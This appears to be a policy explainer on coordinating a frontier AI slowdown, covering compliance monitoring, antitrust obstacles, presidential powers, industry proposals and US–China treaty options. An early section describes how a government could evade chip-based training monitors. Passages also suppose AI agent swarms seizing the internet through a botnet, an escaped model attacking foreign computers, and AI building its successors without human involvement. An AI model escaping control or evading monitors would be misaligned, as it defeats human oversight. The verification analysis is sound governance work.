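IFP thinks US government leadership may be necessary to get rival companies to cooperate. It admits that this could make other governments trust the technology less, but would accept that to save time. This could be a mistake if China later refused to install American-designed monitors and the two countries had to start again together.

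### Withstanding a determined government

Baker and colleagues outlined plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but concluded that governments could probably evade both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they work when a government can threaten the people involved.

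Existing tests fall far short of those conditions. Most of the strongest results come from single chips, small models or simulations, and the researchers usually designed both the monitor and the attempts to evade it. A government could tamper with chips before installation, build power equipment to hide the training rhythm, or spend years studying a monitor before cheating. IFP acknowledges that even the attackers in its larger contest could not match the best a major country could assemble.

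Using several methods together should help, but only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each miss 30% of violations would together miss 2.7%. But a country might defeat three methods at once by learning to train models with infrequent data exchanges, which could get around a cap on network speed, leave less traffic to examine, and weaken the power rhythm that a building's meter is used to detect.

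The tools could be useful sooner against a more cautious opponent. Cankaya designed the re-running method for an operator that cheats only when discovery seems unlikely, and such an operator might comply even if the monitoring had gaps. A government that thought hidden training would give it a decisive military advantage might cheat anyway, and no combination of these tools has yet been tested against such an opponent.

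## Who in the United States could order or agree to a slowdown

Inspectors and monitoring devices can only check compliance with a limit that somebody has already set. In the United States, AI companies could agree on a limit among themselves, the president could try to impose one with existing powers, or Congress could set one by law.

### The competitive trap

*Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

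| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too but 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in either case. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is already too great for anyone to continue, which implies different payoffs.

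A binding rule also changes the payoffs if a regulator fines any company that continues. Both companies do better by slowing if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 1 point, so a regulator who catches only one violation in four would need a fine of more than 4 points.

Credible inspection can help even without a fine, because each company can promise to slow on the condition that the other does too. Suppose two companies choose each quarter for two years whether to slow. If both slow throughout, each gets 24 points. A company that cheats gets 4 points a quarter until its rival notices and 1 point a quarter after that, so it comes out ahead only if it hides the cheating for more than 16 months. In practice, inspectors would have to catch cheating much sooner, because a company could use its secret lead to pull further ahead.

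Companies sometimes pause training on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Parekh notes that OpenAI later disclosed another pause, in September. But OpenAI's competitors were free to keep training both times.

### Amodei's three-step plan

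On 12 September, Amodei proposed a way for the companies to slow down together. Besides the recent acceleration, he cited the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
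2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Most of the slowing would happen in the second step. According to Parekh, Amodei suggested doing this by having companies limit the compute they use for capabilities research, or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match.

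The leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz wrote that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

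On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. Amodei published his own proposals for legislation the same day, and he wants an agency that can stop a training run.

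### Why the companies may not be allowed to agree

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent all US subscribers to those services. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the leaders' exchange six days earlier, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

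Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se too. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

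Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers may not want to spend years litigating the question, because a defendant that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not.

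For illustration, if ten million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after tripling. The largest AI companies could afford that, but a court order to stop cooperating would do more harm to a slowdown.

Felstead also compares the legal risk of the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but they also help prove that competitors made an agreement.

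The subscribers may struggle to prove that there was an agreement in September. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own, and a post agreeing with an essay commits a company to very little. The July statement seems even weaker as evidence because it is a joint request for government action, which antitrust law generally protects. A detailed pacing agreement would be much easier to challenge in court.

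### Clearance and exemptions

Amodei expected this problem, and Huamani quotes him as writing that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies. However, informal encouragement might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies accused of fixing prices would have had no immunity even if government employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

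Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, can issue advisory opinions. Just Security notes that both procedures often take months, which is too slow when cooperation is urgent. Neither a letter nor an opinion would stop subscribers or a state from suing.

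The two agencies could also issue new guidelines. They opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the inquiry that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A slowdown would look suspicious under that test because it is meant to delay some innovation.

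The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, giving companies a defence against antitrust suits when they join voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. This procedure is probably the closest existing fit for a government-supervised slowdown, though officials would have to show that slowing American AI companies serves national defence.

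Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Much of that work, such as sharing test results, doesn't require anyone to hold back a product.

Congress could go further and exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust specialists the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the agencies lacked the mandate and expertise to weigh safety against competition. A third preferred regulation, because the major developers had shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

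The Trump administration has been at least as sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Justice Department's antitrust chief sounded a little more flexible in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, saying he was open to "creative solutions" but would still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

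### What the president could order

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to direct a private company. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. An order requiring companies to slow AI research would therefore need a basis in existing law.

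| Existing power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict foreign access to a model, including access by foreign employees in the United States | American staff could still train and use it at home |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information; direct computing power toward national defence | Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies |
| Federal purchasing | Make safety or pacing rules a condition of government contracts | A company can refuse the contract |

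Export controls have already led Anthropic to take two models offline for several weeks in the summer. They could also disrupt research inside a company, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can legally count as an export. But this would slow companies according to how many foreign researchers they employ rather than how dangerous their models are.

The Defense Production Act would be more useful for gathering information. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required reports from companies training the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one to collect figures on compute use and automated research.

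Using the Act to limit research would be much harder to defend. Officials might argue that chips are scarce and the government needs more of them for defence work, which would leave companies fewer for building new models. A court could reply that Congress gave the president this power to increase defence production, and that a decision with such large economic effects needs clearer authority. The Supreme Court required such authority in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plant emissions. Existing powers therefore seem sufficient to gather information and delay some releases, but probably not to control how quickly a company improves its models internally.

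### The White House Accord

Shortly after the July statement, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But the administration and the companies agreed on voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

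Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these commitments limits speed, so a company could meet both deadlines and still automate its research as fast as it can. The auditors could ease the competitive trap by making it easier to detect a company breaking a promise to slow down, but the companies haven't made that promise yet. The January standards could affect the pace if they require certain controls before a training run begins, though a company could still ignore them without breaking a law.

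Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, dismissed a "constitution" signed by AI leaders, apparently the Accord. She called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Dave Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raises a similar objection to embedded evaluators, who are not backed by government penalties.

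### CAISI's money and powers

A compulsory system would need officials who understand frontier models, and CAISI is the obvious place to find them. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

For comparison, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 to establish CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. If an inspector cost $500,000 a year, including support staff and equipment, placing six at each of five companies would cost $15 million a year. That would exceed the 2024 allowance but leave $69 million of IFP's proposed $84 million budget for testing and other work. The full $84 million would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026.

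Funding alone wouldn't give CAISI the power to slow AI developers down. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and measurements and doesn't license companies. CAISI has tested models mainly through voluntary agreements with their developers. The budget and advisory role IFP proposes would help CAISI recognise when a slowdown was necessary, but another agency or a new law would have to impose it.

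### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November outline would supply that authority. His five principles, as Stanton and Parekh describe them, are:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
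3. Embedded evaluators check safety practices at every frontier company.
4. A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, prevents AI systems from building their successors without human involvement.
5. A qualified agency limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry by blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The second principle closes the gap that his June proposal left for internal models. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but the process would have to be fast, because a legal challenge that took a year could outlast several generations of models.

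For the fifth principle, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute limits because the thresholds reward companies for making models safer. The agency would then have to rely on capability tests, despite their weaknesses.

Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points. State rules could have a wide effect, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

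A law would also largely remove the antitrust problem. Felstead points out that companies are not conspiring with one another when they stop because a statute requires it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the next Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more restrictive bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

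The Act would prohibit superintelligence, whereas Amodei's principles would let a company resume once it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. The Act also goes far beyond the July statement. Its list of precursor traits would have the greatest practical effect. If today's models already have some of those traits, as the title of Reason's article suggests, companies would have to withdraw products that people use every day.

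Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban is close to Amodei's fourth principle, though Casar and Amodei might disagree about how much a company could still use AI in its research.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Stanton reports that a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said AI would be a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so many Republicans would have to support it. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely, but Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of their inaction.

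### Would the leading companies benefit?

Many critics suspect that the companies asking for a slowdown want to protect their own position. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, this would show their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in their favour. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July statement, so the employees' request was not entirely independent of their employers.

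Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf thinks that even if Amodei is sincere, the industry can't restrain itself because its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests.

Amodei partly agrees. Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and postponed training run also partly meet Sacks's challenge, although both steps are small. According to Berkowitz, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

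The details of Amodei's proposal also count somewhat against the charge. He opposes having Congress override stricter state rules or shield compliant companies from lawsuits, and a company that wanted a law for its own protection would probably ask for both.

Still, some pacing rules would help the leading companies more than other rules would. Under a fixed ceiling on capabilities, companies that are behind can keep improving until they reach it, so the leaders lose their advantage. A waiting period or a minimum share of compute for customers slows everyone and may barely change the ranking. Amodei's thresholds would favour companies with large safety teams, such as Anthropic, because they could show more quickly that their safeguards were adequate. A startup would be exempt until it reached the frontier, but it might then face testing costs that a larger rival could easily afford.

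To limit these problems, IFP recommends policies that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Congress could also pay for the tests with public money and subject the agency's senior staff to hiring restrictions like those for bank examiners.

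## Agreements with China and other countries

A US law could slow American companies while Chinese developers carry on, which worries the Trump administration. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership in AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The signatories partly avoid this objection by asking for an international effort, but they don't name the countries that would have to join.

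### Who would have to take part

Anthropic's June post said that labs in several countries would have to stop together. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, interprets this to mean that both the United States and China would have to participate.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain why the United States and China might be enough to begin with. They write that most frontier development happens in these two countries, which together could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by threatening sanctions. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both paused but nobody else did, another country would probably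 catch up in a couple of years.

Those couple of years would be used to recruit everyone else, because training a model at today's frontier will take fewer chips over time. IFP thinks pretraining efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years.

Some countries matter sooner because they supply the industry. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines their factories depend on. A government could undermine an agreement by withholding its factories' production records or by letting companies sell to countries outside it. Countries that host data centers also matter because American and Chinese developers both use a lot of compute abroad.

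IFP also wants the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science to work with China's AI institute on common guidelines and verification techniques. The members, which include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union, have their own AI institutes.

### The size of the American lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and IFP puts the lead at about eight months. Nobody can compare both countries' strongest internal models, so the true figure could be quite different.

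IFP attributes the lead to the United States having about ten times as much AI computing power. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold each year, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's current models in about a year, or sooner by copying.

Chinese companies can copy an American model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. This lets them avoid much of the expensive reinforcement learning behind the original. IFP cites a US industry estimate that preventing distillation would add about seven months to the American lead, though the industry has a commercial interest in a high figure. Distillation works less well when the copying model is much smaller than the original, so a shortage of chips limits what Chinese companies can gain from it.

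Theft would be worse, because a company with a model's stolen weights has the model itself. IFP thinks well-resourced, state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't stop them. If an American company built a model that could do all of its AI research, the thieves could use it to develop their own next model.

Better protection is expensive but affordable. RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept data center built to protect model weights would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. The larger version would cost less than 4% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, although it would probably hold only a small part of a frontier company's chips.

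### If American companies slowed down first

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. This is longer than the current lead because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

The group would prefer an international agreement, but it would start with domestic rules if the American or Chinese government resisted one. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it didn't, American officials would still gain experience that could help them set up a later agreement. If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

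The group also doubts that racing would protect the US lead while American security is poor, since China might obtain superhuman AI right after US companies built it. If those companies slowed down and rushed to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when AI became superhuman.

The time available depends on how much American companies slow down and how much Chinese companies rely on their work. If the lead is measured in months of progress at the current American speed, and both countries' speeds are fractions of that speed, then

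months until China catches up = lead ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

After an American halt, a four-month lead would last a year if Chinese companies progressed at a third of the current American speed, and an eight-month lead would last a year at two thirds of that speed. The table compares this with a less favourable case, in which Chinese companies match the current American speed without American help.

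| American companies | China slows down without new American work to copy | China continues at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 12 months | 4 to 8 months |
| Continue at half speed | 4 years or never | 8 to 16 months |

The estimate of "4 years or never" is probably too optimistic, because American companies working at half speed would still produce advances that Chinese companies could copy. Even so, a partial slowdown would use up the American lead much more slowly than a complete halt.

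Speeding up again would also require early warning. Suppose officials need three months to establish that a Chinese company is about to overtake American companies, which then need another three months to train a better model. Those six months would be soon enough if the Chinese company needed a year to catch up, but not if it needed four months. The Chinese company might also keep its best model secret, and officials might then never get the warning.

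Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are another reason for doubt. Chinese companies have usually published their models' weights, though IFP isn't sure they will continue. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, anyone who could pay for the compute would have that ability permanently. An American slowdown might delay such a model if its developer relied on distilling American models, but it wouldn't prevent it.

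American companies could also download a Chinese model and use it for AI research, so a domestic waiting period would have to cover foreign models too. Open-weight models matter less for the danger of losing control of AI systems that build their successors, as long as they are well behind the frontier.

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules could probably gain at most a year or so if China didn't regulate too, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The case for starting with domestic rules is therefore strongest if a year of safety and security work would make a large difference, or if China is likely to follow.

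### Whether export controls help

IFP wants the United States to extend its AI lead before it has to give up some of that lead. A larger lead would let American companies move compute from automated research to safety work and would give the government more leverage in negotiations. IFP recommends banning exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of immersion lithography machines, which print very fine circuits onto chips. It also wants Congress to require location checks on chips to prevent smuggling.

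IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. It thinks all its measures together could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. The lead is now eight months, and preventing distillation would add seven, so at least nine more would have to come mainly from the larger compute advantage.

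The administration has moved in this direction. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on 16 November, including on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China can still buy NVIDIA's H200 with a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. He also played down the differences he had described between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions.

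However, controls could make an agreement harder to reach and to check. As China makes more of its own chips, a registry based on American sales covers a smaller share of the chips China has. A larger American lead could also make China less willing to sign. If an agreement froze each country's compute at its current level, China would be held to about a tenth of what the United States has, and it might reasonably suspect that the agreement was intended to keep it behind.

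On the other hand, fewer chips in China would mean fewer to inspect, and the United States could offer to relax its controls in return for compliance. MIRI's proposed treaty includes a similar incentive, since only members could own large numbers of chips.

Three days after the November controls, Trump and Xi still met and agreed on a principle for military AI. But that principle did not require either country to give up any compute, so their agreement is little evidence of whether controls would block a more demanding one.

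### Three kinds of agreement

The United States and China could each limit their own companies, negotiate shared limits, or lead a treaty like the one MIRI has drafted.

| | Parallel national limits | US–China agreement | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Each country sets its own | Both accept shared limits | Members halt progress toward superintelligence |
| Inspection | National inspectors, plus each country's spying on the other | Auditors and devices that both accept | Monitored chips, inspections of suspected sites, intelligence |
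| Response to violations | Loosen one's own limits | Protest, suspend or leave | Sanctions, then stronger measures |
| Exit | Change national law | Terms to be negotiated | No AI chips for non-members |

Parallel limits need no treaty, so they could start soonest. For example, the United States could require that a minimum share of compute go to serving customers, and tighten that requirement if China did the same. But American officials would have no right to enter a Chinese data center to check compliance. If they wrongly concluded that China was cheating, they might loosen their own limits, China might respond in kind, and both could be racing again.

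The AI Futures Project would use broadly the same limits in a negotiated agreement as in its domestic plan, but would give inspectors more access. It would also have both countries publish all their AI research, which would make checks easier and discourage capabilities work. Agreeing on auditors would take longer than having the US government appoint them. If the countries had not prepared, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

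IFP suggests that the two countries start with smaller steps, such as developing common guidelines for automated AI research. They could also discuss which verification tools they would use and whether to inspect each other or appoint a third party. Some American and Chinese companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so there is a precedent for common guidelines.

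A two-country agreement would also need penalties for small violations, or a country that caught the other cheating could do little except complain or leave. The rules for leaving would matter just as much. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic cites as a precedent for verification, let either side withdraw with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019. The current American lead in AI is also about six months.

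### MIRI's draft treaty

The full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much stricter. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would also have to prevent activities that materially advance toward it. If someone exceeded the training limits without permission, members would assume they were trying to build superintelligence.

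Inspectors would monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips. The ban on some algorithm research would be harder to enforce, because this research may need only a few people and ordinary computers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. It therefore thinks governments could keep track of many of them.

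An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. If it had credible information about dangerous work, it could call for a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year.

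The consensus rule seems to let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but blocking an inspection under that convention takes a three-quarters majority of its executive council. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information that the treaty's staff collect and letting them investigate independently. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. But if either country vetoed an inspection, the other might have to act on intelligence that it couldn't show to anyone else.

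Members would first try to settle disputes, then begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, Scher and colleagues would let members use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which seems to allow sabotage or military force. These measures could also apply to countries that never joined.

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Before lifting them, members might require several years of researchers solving alignment problems, and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.

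A country that left early would become a non-member, and the draft denies non-members AI chips and the means of making them. That would hurt China much less than a country that imports all its chips. Withdrawal has also been a problem for nuclear treaties. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

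Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the US lead, could expose sensitive information and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it, so they propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and other ways to build confidence.

### Unused chips and a collapsing agreement

If companies keep buying chips while an agreement limits AI research, they could use those chips for research as soon as the agreement ends. The AI Futures Project calls this buildup "dry tinder" and warns that it could make AI advance very quickly if the agreement collapses.

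Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and the agreement lets it use 5 for capabilities research. Its total compute doubles every year as it serves more customers, but the limit stays at 5. After three years, it has 800 units. If the agreement then collapses and the company moves half its compute to capabilities research, its research compute jumps from 5 units to 400, an 80-fold increase. Any discoveries its researchers had been unable to use under the agreement would add to the jump.

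This could also make a collapse more likely, because a country that expects its rival to leave has a reason to leave first. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret foreign project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

To deal with this, the AI Futures Project proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario for an international agreement. The term, adapted from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, presumably means that a country breaking the agreement would expect to lose its own chips, so it would have little to gain.

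But each country would have to let a rival threaten its extremely valuable data centers, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction. Undeclared chips would also become more valuable, since they might survive an attack. The AI Futures Project recommends acting now to keep the number of undeclared chips small.

A simpler solution is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other countries would then have plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they want people to keep using existing AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement instead. Converting data centers to run only inference would be easier to undo than dismantling the chips.

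### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No commitment the US and China have announced limits training, compute or automated research. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former US officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

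Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its term for all AI, while China called them an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

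The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

The incident channel could be useful after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, US officials could warn China and explain that they had not ordered the attack. But by mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

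On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could help with pacing later, because a shared capability threshold would mean little if the two countries measured capabilities differently.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it didn't specify any. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

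### Chinese views of a slowdown

During his September visit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's remark is compatible with slowing AI development, but it isn't a request to do so.

The Fudan University researchers were much more sceptical. They published their analysis in June, before the statement, in response to Anthropic's argument for a possible pause. They doubted that anyone could verify a pause, because companies can train models secretly in private data centers and there were no common standards or independent inspectors. They added that models change within weeks or months, so several generations could pass while governments negotiated. They concluded that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily.

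They also argued that a pause couldn't cover the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. This objection is weaker for now, because few of those groups have enough compute to train a frontier model, but it will become stronger as training gets cheaper.

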